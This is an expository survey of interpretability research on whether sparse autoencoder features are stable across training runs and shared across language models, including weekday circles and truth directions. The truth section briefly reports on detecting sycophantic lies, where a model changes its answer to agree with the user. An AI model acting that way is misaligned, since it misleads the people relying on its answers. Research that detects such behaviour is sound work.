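One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE trained on the same layer. In GPT-2, latents with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in an SAE half the size had cosine similarities of about 0.3 with it. Latents with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because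 the SAE then counted the same information twice.

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for combinations of features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two of them are active for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can use one for each coloured shape, so that only one is active. Training for sparsity favours the second arrangement, although "blue square" is not a more basic unit than "blue" or "square".

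Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The decompositions are incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, they suggest that two SAEs can differ in how finely they divide the same information, and that a difference in size alone can make dictionaries from two models look less alike.

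### How often each feature comes back

If a feature from one run is missing from a second, comparing the two doesn't show whether the feature is rare across runs or just absent from the second. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They trained every SAE on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's direction. They divided this count by 95 to estimate the probability that the feature reappears in another run.

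They call a feature stable if this estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, meaning the feature reappeared in no more than four of the 95 runs. By this standard, 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. Their comparison on the same layer shows that the result depends on the sparsity rule.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
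|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The L1 penalty almost eliminates unstable features but makes the reconstruction worse. This fits the small example above, where the penalty broke a tie that TopK did not, though that example concerns activations, not how directions are learned.

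The 52% here and the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Their 30% is the share of features that match between two runs, while the 52% is the share that reappear in nearly all of 95 runs, which is a harder test. The GPT-2 figure comparable to theirs is the mean reappearance probability, about 75%.

The gap between 30% and 75% probably has several causes. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match as well. Their Llama dictionary had eight times as many latents, and they used feedforward outputs from a much larger model. One-to-one pairing explains little of the gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches with the Hungarian algorithm.

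Neither dictionary size nor model size has a simple effect on the unstable share. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2. Gemma-2 2B, the largest model they tested, had some of the lowest unstable shares. Even for GPT-2 at layer 7 with 16,384 latents, their comparison across models gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable, so the headline figures are best treated as approximate.

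### Which features matter to the model

Unstable features would be a smaller problem if they had little effect on the model's predictions. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues set some features to zero, replaced GPT-2's hidden state with the resulting reconstruction, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They zeroed either N random stable features or 4N random unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones). Zeroing the unstable features harmed both the predictions and the reconstruction much less.

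According to automatic descriptions, unstable features mostly respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable features more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and topics. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. From the descriptions alone, GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy.

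For most purposes, then, researchers lose little by ignoring the unstable features. But the masking test averages over all tokens, so it could miss a feature that matters a lot on the few tokens where it is active.

### A shared subspace under the unstable features

When a feature from one SAE doesn't appear in another, the second SAE may lack that information, or it may have divided the same region differently, as in the three-dimensional example with French, legal language and questions. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of different divisions in the geometry of the decoder directions.

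They first measured how many dimensions each group of features occupies, using effective rank. The effective rank of a matrix of directions is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where the pᵢ are its singular values divided by their sum. It equals the number of dimensions when the directions spread evenly over them, and is lower when the directions concentrate in a few. For equal numbers of features, the effective rank was 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions for unstable features and 80–81% for stable ones.

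They then took the leading dimensions of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable features those dimensions captured. The subspace from one run closely approximated the subspace from another. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked about as well on a different SAE. The unstable features thus occupy roughly the same region in each run, although their individual directions change.

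This region is large, with an effective rank of 59–65%, or about 450 to 500 dimensions. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of a random direction's squared length. Since some overlap would occur by chance, the evidence for a shared subspace is how close the match between runs is to the match within a run.

### The synthetic model

To check whether a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each artificial hidden state is the sum of eight randomly chosen features, each with a weight of one. The team trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on this data and compared the learned directions with the true ones.

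The 80 generic features have only one sparse solution. Any 32 generic directions in 32 dimensions are linearly independent, and two different sets of eight contain at most 16 directions in total. Two such sets therefore never produce the same sum, whatever their positive weights. An SAE that learns the wrong directions reconstructs the data less accurately.

This argument fails in the plane because any three directions there are linearly dependent. A hidden state contains 1.6 of the plane's features on average, and their sum is a point in the plane. Any two directions with that point between them can reproduce it exactly. An SAE can therefore cover the plane with a few directions at almost any angles, and another run can learn different angles and reconstruct just as well.

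The generic features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. Yet the subspaces that the SAEs learned for this second group overlapped between seeds clearly more than random subspaces would. The same pattern held for other values of k and for shared subspaces of other dimensions.

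But free choice of angles within the plane can't fully explain the figure of 0.25. If each SAE had 20 latents at random angles in the plane, about 99.7% of them would have a counterpart in another run with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). At a threshold of 0.95, almost 90% would still have one. The learned latents must therefore bunch together at different angles in different runs, or point partly out of the plane. This objection matters less for real models, because two random directions in a subspace of several hundred dimensions almost never have a cosine as high as 0.7.

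The data also contain enough information to find the true features in the plane. About a third of the artificial hidden states contain exactly one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected cases where the SAE used exactly one unstable latent, and added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error. If the SAE has the generic features right, this leaves the true feature. Sorting the resulting vectors into 20 clusters gave directions much closer to the true ones. But when the team froze these directions and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction did not improve, so the SAE's training objective did not favor the true features.

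### Other sources of disagreement

Gerasimov and colleagues say their model shows one way unstable features can arise, but does not prove that every unstable feature in a real language model arises this way. There is good evidence for at least one other cause. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated data from random directions in 768 dimensions, with no special plane and about 60 features active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered a dictionary of 3,072 features almost perfectly, with a mean cosine of 0.98 to the true directions. With 12,288 features, the mean cosine fell to 0.18, although the sparse solution was still unique in principle.

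Choi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the encoder, which has to estimate all the activations in a single step. They replaced it with an iterative search for the best sparse activations for each hidden state, and added steps to correct the activations' sizes and discourage duplicate directions. This method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings.

Choi and colleagues' method raised the mean cosine similarity between seeds to 0.84 on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and two vision models. That is 17.6% above the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% above the best of them. The correlation between matched activations improved more, by 13.3% over the best alternative. Some of the disagreement between SAEs therefore comes from how they are trained, at least in small models. The study did not test models with billions of parameters.

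More training data reduces the instability but does not remove it. In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept rising slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although the reconstruction was already close to the reference with far fewer tokens. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE's features are reproducible.

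### Using stability as a filter

Researchers could use stability to decide which latents to trust before comparing models. To test whether stability reflects anything the model has learned, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. They found almost no stable features over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Automatic descriptions of these SAEs' latents could still score well, which agrees with the warning in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) that high scores don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned.

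Such a filter only works if the runs are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. Latents from two of these SAEs may therefore match partly because they had the same initial weights. The same problem may affect the results of Ghosh and colleagues. In two of the three matched pairs they list as examples, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with different seeds.

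Gerasimov and colleagues also used stability to build better dictionaries. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. During this training, some of its features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

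## Do different language models have the same sparse features?

Researchers compare the sparse features of different language models either by training an SAE on each model separately and pairing latents that are active on the same text, or by training one dictionary for several models together, so that each latent is meant to represent the same thing in all of them. Matches between separate SAEs are better evidence that each model has the feature on its own, because nothing in the training encourages the SAEs to match. But even when two SAEs are trained on the same model, many of the features in one are missing from the other, so this method can miss features that the models share.

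### Pairing latents after training

Researchers match each latent in one model with the latent in the other model whose activations on the same text correlate most strongly with its own. The models normally need the same tokenizer so that the activations line up token by token.

In the earlier *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared single neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. Across 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons consistently had a counterpart active on the same inputs. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, so the low figure may reflect how individual neurons behave more than what the models represent.

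Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared neurons and SAE latents in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token. The two models share training data and a tokenizer. The team trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 24,576 latents after every layer, then searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia latent. They also ran the search between two training runs of Pythia, and between two SAEs on the same Pythia model, and repeated all three comparisons with models of 2.8 billion parameters.

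| What is compared | Mean best correlation, small models | Mean best correlation, 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Two SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| SAEs on two training runs of Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| SAEs on Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |
| Neurons of Pythia and Mamba | 0.291 | not tested |

The search covers more than half a million Mamba latents, so some high correlations could be due to chance. But with random latents as sparse as Mamba's, the mean correlation stayed below 0.2. The matches also follow the order of the layers. A feature from layer 4 of 12 in Pythia usually has its best match near layer 8 of 24 in Mamba.

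In the small models, the mean correlation between Pythia and Mamba features is 0.681, which is 0.319 below a perfect match. Two SAEs trained on the same model already fall 0.194 below a perfect match, so about 60% of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba may come from the SAEs. Changing the architecture as well as the training run lowers the correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the training run alone. This figure may be slightly too low, because Mamba has twice as many layers to search for a match.

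The matches vary widely around the average. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents have a match above 0.95, and these are mostly simple, such as detectors of a single word or punctuation mark. Latents that GPT-4o rated as more complex tend to have weaker matches. Wang and colleagues suggest that two latents can represent the same broad theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which gives a correlation of perhaps 0.3 to 0.8. A middling correlation could therefore mean either a different feature or the same feature with a different emphasis, so the team could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. Latents whose best match was below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

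Agreement is much lower between models that have less in common. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained separate TopK SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four developers and use four tokenizers. The median correlation between best-matched latents was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs on Qwen3 that differed only in seed. This wide gap is more likely due to the different training data and tokenizers, and to searching only one layer per model, than to TopK. When Wang and colleagues switched to TopK, the mean correlation was still 0.643 between Pythia and Mamba, compared with 0.726 between seeds.

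### Do paired features have the same geometry?

Latents whose activations match across models may still have decoder directions that are arranged differently, so Lan and colleagues applied similarity scores to those directions. They hypothesized that SAEs on different models may learn different features, but that these features span similar spaces.

They paired latents by correlation and then filtered the pairs. They removed latents for punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, required the two latents in a pair to share at least one of their five most activating tokens, and kept only one-to-one pairs. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. They then made a matrix for each model, with one decoder direction per row and paired latents in matching rows, and computed SVCCA and RSA. In the earlier comparisons, each row was a text. A high SVCCA means that linear projections of the two sets of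 directions correlate across the pairs. A high RSA means that features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. Middle layers agreed best in every model family where the team compared many layers. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models share some highly similar subspaces of features. Other parts of their feature spaces do not match, and a notable fraction of features is specific to one SAE. They also found that latents can match fairly well by activation even when their directions are arranged differently. Some sets of latents had a mean activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03.

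The team also scored groups of latents whose top tokens belonged to one topic. The table gives the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the average size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers, about 0.8/√n.

| Topic | Paired latents (n) | SVCCA | SVCCA with shuffled pairs | 0.8/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
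| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

All six topics score far above the shuffled pairs. But the shuffled scores are almost exactly what we would expect if SVCCA compared a single number per feature in each model. If it had compared even five dimensions, 24 shuffled pairs would score about 0.4 by chance. The published values therefore seem to depend on one leading dimension in each model. They show that the paired features line up along that dimension, but not that the whole spaces match. RSA uses all the dimensions, so its value of about 0.2 is probably a better measure of how similar the geometry is.

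Two further checks in the study are hard to interpret. In the first, an SAE trained on a Pythia-70M with random weights had very little in common with one trained on the real model, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. This suggests that the agreement between real models depends on what they have learned. But both SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, and even between real models, SAEs trained this briefly kept only 2–4% of pairs. In the second, two briefly trained SAEs on the same Pythia-70M, differing only in seed, had an average same-layer SVCCA of 0.376, lower than the best scores between different models.

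Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, used the same method on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and got similar results. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layers 14 and 19, and RSA at 0.22, while random pairs had an SVCCA of at most 0.034. They do not report what share of latents their filters kept. When they merged topics, emotions and time scored 0.62 and nature and people 0.63, but countries and people scored only 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. The team suggests that models seldom group countries with people in training, but the measure may also be responsible. If one linear map took both groups of features to their counterparts, it would do the same for the merged group, but a score that depends on one leading dimension can fall sharply when merging changes which dimension leads.

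### Training one dictionary for several models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that computes a single set of latent activations from several models' hidden states. A separate decoder for each model then reconstructs that model's hidden state from these activations. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find differences between a model and its fine-tuned version. A universal SAE, a design first built for vision models, has a separate encoder as well as a separate decoder for each model. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces the activations, and every model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's hidden state from them.

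SharedSAE also has an encoder and a decoder for each model. Ognev and colleagues trained it on the same four models of about 1 billion parameters, with 32,768 latents, using hidden states from about 85% of the way through each model. Latent 8,319, for example, has a different direction in each model. The models share only its index and, if training succeeds, the texts on which it is active.

The models split text differently, so their tokens must first be aligned. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another produces "198" and "9". The alignment procedure steps through all four token sequences together. If the next tokens don't spell the same text, it extends whichever sequence has covered the least text until all four match. It then takes each model's hidden state at the last token of the matched stretch. In 93% of cases, a single token per model was enough. The procedure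 produced 4 million aligned positions from English educational web pages.

At each position, model m's encoder computes a list of activations a_m, one per latent. In half of the training steps, SharedSAE chooses 128 latents for all four models jointly:

I = TopK(a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖).

Dividing by the lengths matters because the models' hidden states differ in size by up to three orders of magnitude. Without this division, Gemma contributed 93% of the total and in effect determined which latents were used for all four models. In the other half of the steps, SharedSAE picks one model at random and uses its top 128 latents for all four. This trains each encoder to work when only its own model is running.

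Each decoder then reconstructs its own model's hidden state from that model's activations on the chosen latents, and separately from each of the other models' activations, rescaled to the right overall size. The training loss is the average error of the four self-reconstructions plus the average error of the twelve cross-reconstructions. The cross-reconstruction term pushes each latent to carry the same information in every model.

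When each model ran alone, SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Replacing the hidden states with SharedSAE's reconstructions harmed next-token prediction only slightly more than replacing them with the separate SAEs' reconstructions. On the same data, a universal SAE explained 76.0% of the variance and a crosscoder explained 57.4%.

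### How much of the sharing does training impose?

One objection is that SharedSAE's training rewards agreement between models, so finding agreement afterwards proves little. Measurements with joint selection are especially weak evidence, because the models then use the same latents by construction. In SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, the median correlation between models was 0.94 with joint selection but 0.00 when each model selected its latents separately, mainly because rarely active latents no longer matched across models.

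Ognev and colleagues reply that SharedSAE's models still agree when each one runs alone. Each model's encoder selected 128 latents per token, and all four models had about 59 in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These common latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance. The median correlation between models was 0.785, compared with 0.428 for matched separate SAEs on the same sample. SharedSAE's median correlation was 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which it was not trained on.

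Running the models separately removes the agreement that joint selection creates at test time, but not the agreement that training creates. When the team removed the cross-reconstruction term from an earlier version, the correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, so that term produces some of the agreement.

Training can't make an encoder read information that a model's hidden states lack. An encoder is a linear map followed by a cut-off, so agreement on new text shows that all four models hold much the same information in a form that is close to linearly readable. It doesn't show that they represent that information with the same individual features. In the earlier three-dimensional example, an encoder trained alongside model A's would learn to read French from model B, and the two models would appear to share a latent for French although B has no such feature. Joint training still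 imposes the choice of features, so the separate SAEs, which have much lower correlations, are the fairer test of whether the models' features are the same.

The scarcity of model-specific latents is weak evidence for the same reason. Ognev and colleagues looked for latents that respond in only one model and confirmed 24 (0.07% of the dictionary), 21 of them in Gemma. But the training discourages such latents because they don't help reconstruct the other models' activations. Features specific to one model could account for some of the variance that SharedSAE fails to explain.

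The decoder directions agree much less than the activations do. For latents that all four models use, the RSA score between the models' decoder directions was 0.31, compared with 0.00 for shuffled pairs. So latents that respond to the same text in two models are arranged only somewhat similarly in the models' spaces. This is better evidence that features match by activation than that models share directions.

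A comparison with linear maps supports the same conclusion. The best linear map from one model's hidden states to another's explained 61% of the variance on average, while the shared latents explained 73% and did better for all twelve ordered pairs of models. Part of this advantage is artificial, because the test gave SharedSAE the scale of the target model's activations. Replacing that information with a fixed scale lowered an earlier version's explained variance by about 6 percentage points.

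### Labels and steering

A shared dictionary would save the most work if researchers could label a latent in one model and reuse the label in all the others. To test this, Ognev and colleagues labeled 90 latents separately in each of four models, using the text that most activated the latent in that model, and then compared the labels. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the latents and partly agreed for the other two. Most of the 90 latents concerned phrases or grammar, 24 concerned single words, and 15 abstract topics or kinds of discourse.

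The team chose most of these latents from those that many models used and whose activations already correlated between models, so they are not a fair sample of the dictionary. In a separate test on 100 latents of varying frequency, automatically written descriptions were clear enough for only about 11% of the combinations of latent and model. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4–10%, so the latents or the automatic descriptions seem to be the problem rather than the shared dictionary. Descriptions that were clear in at least one model mostly remained clear in the others.

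The team also steered the models with 12 labelled latents, ten for higher-level concepts and two for particular words. In each model, they added the latent's direction from that model's own decoder to the hidden state while the model continued 16 prompts. A panel of language models, which were not told the condition behind each text, then judged whether the concept appeared and how coherent the text was. This tested whether latents with the same number have the same effect in different models, not whether a direction can be transferred from one model to another.

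At the latent's typical strong activation, the share of continuations containing the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. Doubling the strength raised the gain to 30 to 42 points but made the text clearly less coherent. At four times the original strength, the gain was about 50 points and the text became incoherent. Random latents at matched strength changed the share by at most 4 points.

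At double strength, latents for geological strata and for text in capitals steered all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition steered three. Latents for month names, large quantifiers and citation years did not steer any model at any strength. Ognev and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing features that detect something in the input from features that affect the output, so a latent can respond to the word "March" in four models without making any of them write it.

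Even where latents have the same label, their effects match only partly. For each latent, the team listed the 30 tokens it made most likely in each model. The typical overlap between two models' lists was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This is probably an underestimate, because words with the same meaning in different languages didn't count as matches. The geology latent, for example, promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

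### Attaching a new model

Ognev and colleagues also attached new models to a finished dictionary. They froze the existing encoders and decoders, which fixes what each latent responds to, and trained only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. In half of the steps the original models jointly selected the latents, and in the other half the new model selected them alone. The dictionary explained 78% of the variance in Qwen3.5-2B when that model ran alone, but only 35% when training left out the steps in which the new model selected the latents.

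To test the method, they left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and attached the fourth. When run alone, the attached models averaged 98% of the performance of their separate SAEs, and their activations agreed with the other models' as well as if they had been included from the start. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in most of its layers (97%), for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B (101%), and for Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer made none of the original four models (101%).

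This answers part of the objection about imposed sharing. The new model did not influence which features are in the dictionary, so the agreement can't be a compromise between it and the other models. But its encoder learned to reproduce the other models' feature selections, so the result again shows that the new model contains the information, not that it would divide that information into the same features.

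High explained variance also doesn't show that the frozen dictionary covers everything important in the new model. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the team measured reconstruction on web pages, where features for refusing requests or following a conversation would rarely be active, so their absence would hardly lower the score. The team also didn't test models with more than about 2 billion parameters, or test hidden states from text in other languages at scale, so it is unknown whether one dictionary would also work for larger or multilingual models.

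## Which concepts take up a subspace instead of one direction?

Two models' features may match poorly because the concept takes up a plane, so there is no single direction to find. A poor match therefore doesn't always mean that the models differ or that the method found the wrong directions.

### Features with more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that maps each relevant input to a point in a space of one or more dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first case, and dog breeds with one direction each are an example of the second. A feature is multi-dimensional in the strict sense only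 if it is irreducible, meaning that no choice of axes splits it in either way.

The day of the week is the standard example of a concept that takes up a subspace instead of one direction. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so the second is needed to tell them apart. The coordinates also depend on each other, because when the first is 1, the second must be 0. Both are non-zero on six of the seven days. Rotating the axes changes the numbers, but the coordinates still depend on each other and are still both non-zero on at least six days.

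When a concept is represented as a circle in a plane, any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane describes it equally well. If models A and B share the same circle but B's axes are turned by 45 degrees relative to A's, each of B's axes has a cosine of 0.71 in absolute value with both of A's, so there is no reason to pair it with either one.

Models A and B do share a direction for each day, even though representing the day of the week requires a plane. A map that matches their hidden states takes A's Monday to B's Monday, so the direction from the centre of the circle to Monday is shared. A probe along that direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday.

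### Weekday circles in several models

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for features that take up more than one dimension. They expected an SAE to represent a circle, such as the days of the week, with many latents at neighbouring angles. Using only two latents would require both to be active for most days, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore grouped latents with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for years of the 20th century in GPT-2. They found few other interpretable cases and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

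The team tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The team then moved the hidden state to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

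These results show that several models represent the days of the week in a circle, but they don't show that a map from one model to another, fitted on text that doesn't mention those days, would take each day to its counterpart.

### Do the points between the days mean anything?

If every angle on the circle had a meaning, an SAE could place its latents at almost any angles, much as in the synthetic low-rank model, and the angles might differ between runs. Each day provides a natural direction for a latent if the model uses only seven angles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the general problem and treats the manifold, a curve or curved surface of concept values, as the object to recover.

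Engels and colleagues saw some signs of continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused similar shifts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same amount along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours.

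The team also moved the hidden state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the response at layer 28. Steps between days produced a response 3.7 times as strong as steps near a day in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 times as strong in Mistral-7B, but only 1.3 times as strong in GPT-2 XL. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the hidden state along one day's direction towards the centre of the circle, not around its edge.

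Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that researchers don't yet fully understand why some regions respond weakly to steering, and that weekdays are already a discrete concept. A continuous concept such as colour could behave differently. They also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without calculating with it. The plane still describes well where the days lie, but the seven directions within it may be better units to match across models.

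### Truth as a plane

In 2023, *The Geometry of Truth* reported clear linear structure in the hidden states of true and false statements. But probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", failed on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure by a two-dimensional subspace, which they found in LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. They model the hidden state as

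h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Truth therefore moves affirmative statements along t_G + t_P and negated statements along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, these two directions are perpendicular as well, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements does no better than chance on negated ones. A probe along t_G works for both.

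Unlike the weekday circle, this plane is reducible, and in two ways. In a balanced set of statements, τ and τp are independent, so the plane splits into general truth and a part that depends on negation. It also splits into the truth of affirmative statements and the truth of negated statements, which are never active together. Two models could share the plane and divide it in either way. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G is an elementary feature or a combination of others. Bürger replied that the team could not rule out a combination, but t_G also worked on new topics and new kinds of statement.

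Later studies partly support a general truth direction. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G on Qwen3-32B, and this direction perfectly separated true from false among both affirmative and negated statements. In 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, it ranked a random true statement above a random false one 94–100% of the time. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) found that hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters, and that mixtures of probes did not solve the problem of transfer between tasks.

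*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to certain kinds of truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, transferred well to one another. They mostly failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together detected every kind, so poor transfer between two probes doesn't rule out a general direction.

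Ying and colleagues then removed the general direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe, repeating this to get five mutually perpendicular directions that all worked across domains. This doesn't prove that truth has five dimensions, because the same result could occur if truth shifted the hidden state along a single direction. A probe often lies at an angle to that direction because training also steers it away from noise, so removing the probe's direction leaves part of the shift for the next probe to find.

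### A shared subspace for reasoning

Two studies from 2026 compare subspaces across models, though neither subspace represents a single multi-dimensional concept in the sense above. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 324 short texts that express 18 reasoning concepts in six forms, including English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation. In each of five models, they averaged the hidden states for each concept and kept the ten leading principal components of the 18 averages, which they call a format-agnostic reasoning subspace. Among the ten pairs of models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest mean canonical correlation, at 0.79. Two Qwen models had a mean of 0.92.

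Yuan and Su give no chance level for these correlations, and it could be high. If the ten coordinates depended only on which concept a text expressed, each model's coordinates would span a ten-dimensional subspace of the same 17-dimensional space, because the averages of 18 concepts differ along at most 17 dimensions. Two such subspaces chosen at random share at least three dimensions, and their canonical correlations average about 0.70. Real hidden states also vary within each concept, which probably lowers the chance level. Shuffling the concepts in one model before computing the correlations would show how much of the 0.79 comes from the concepts being related in similar ways in both models.

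The evidence that models use this subspace is also limited. Yuan and Su replaced its ten dimensions with those from the same concept in another form, and 90–96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. But replacing ten random dimensions preserved about 99%, so a high percentage can mean that the change had little effect. Replacing the ten dimensions with the most variance preserved only 60–74%, which suggests that the reasoning subspace contains little information about form.

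### A shared component of sycophancy

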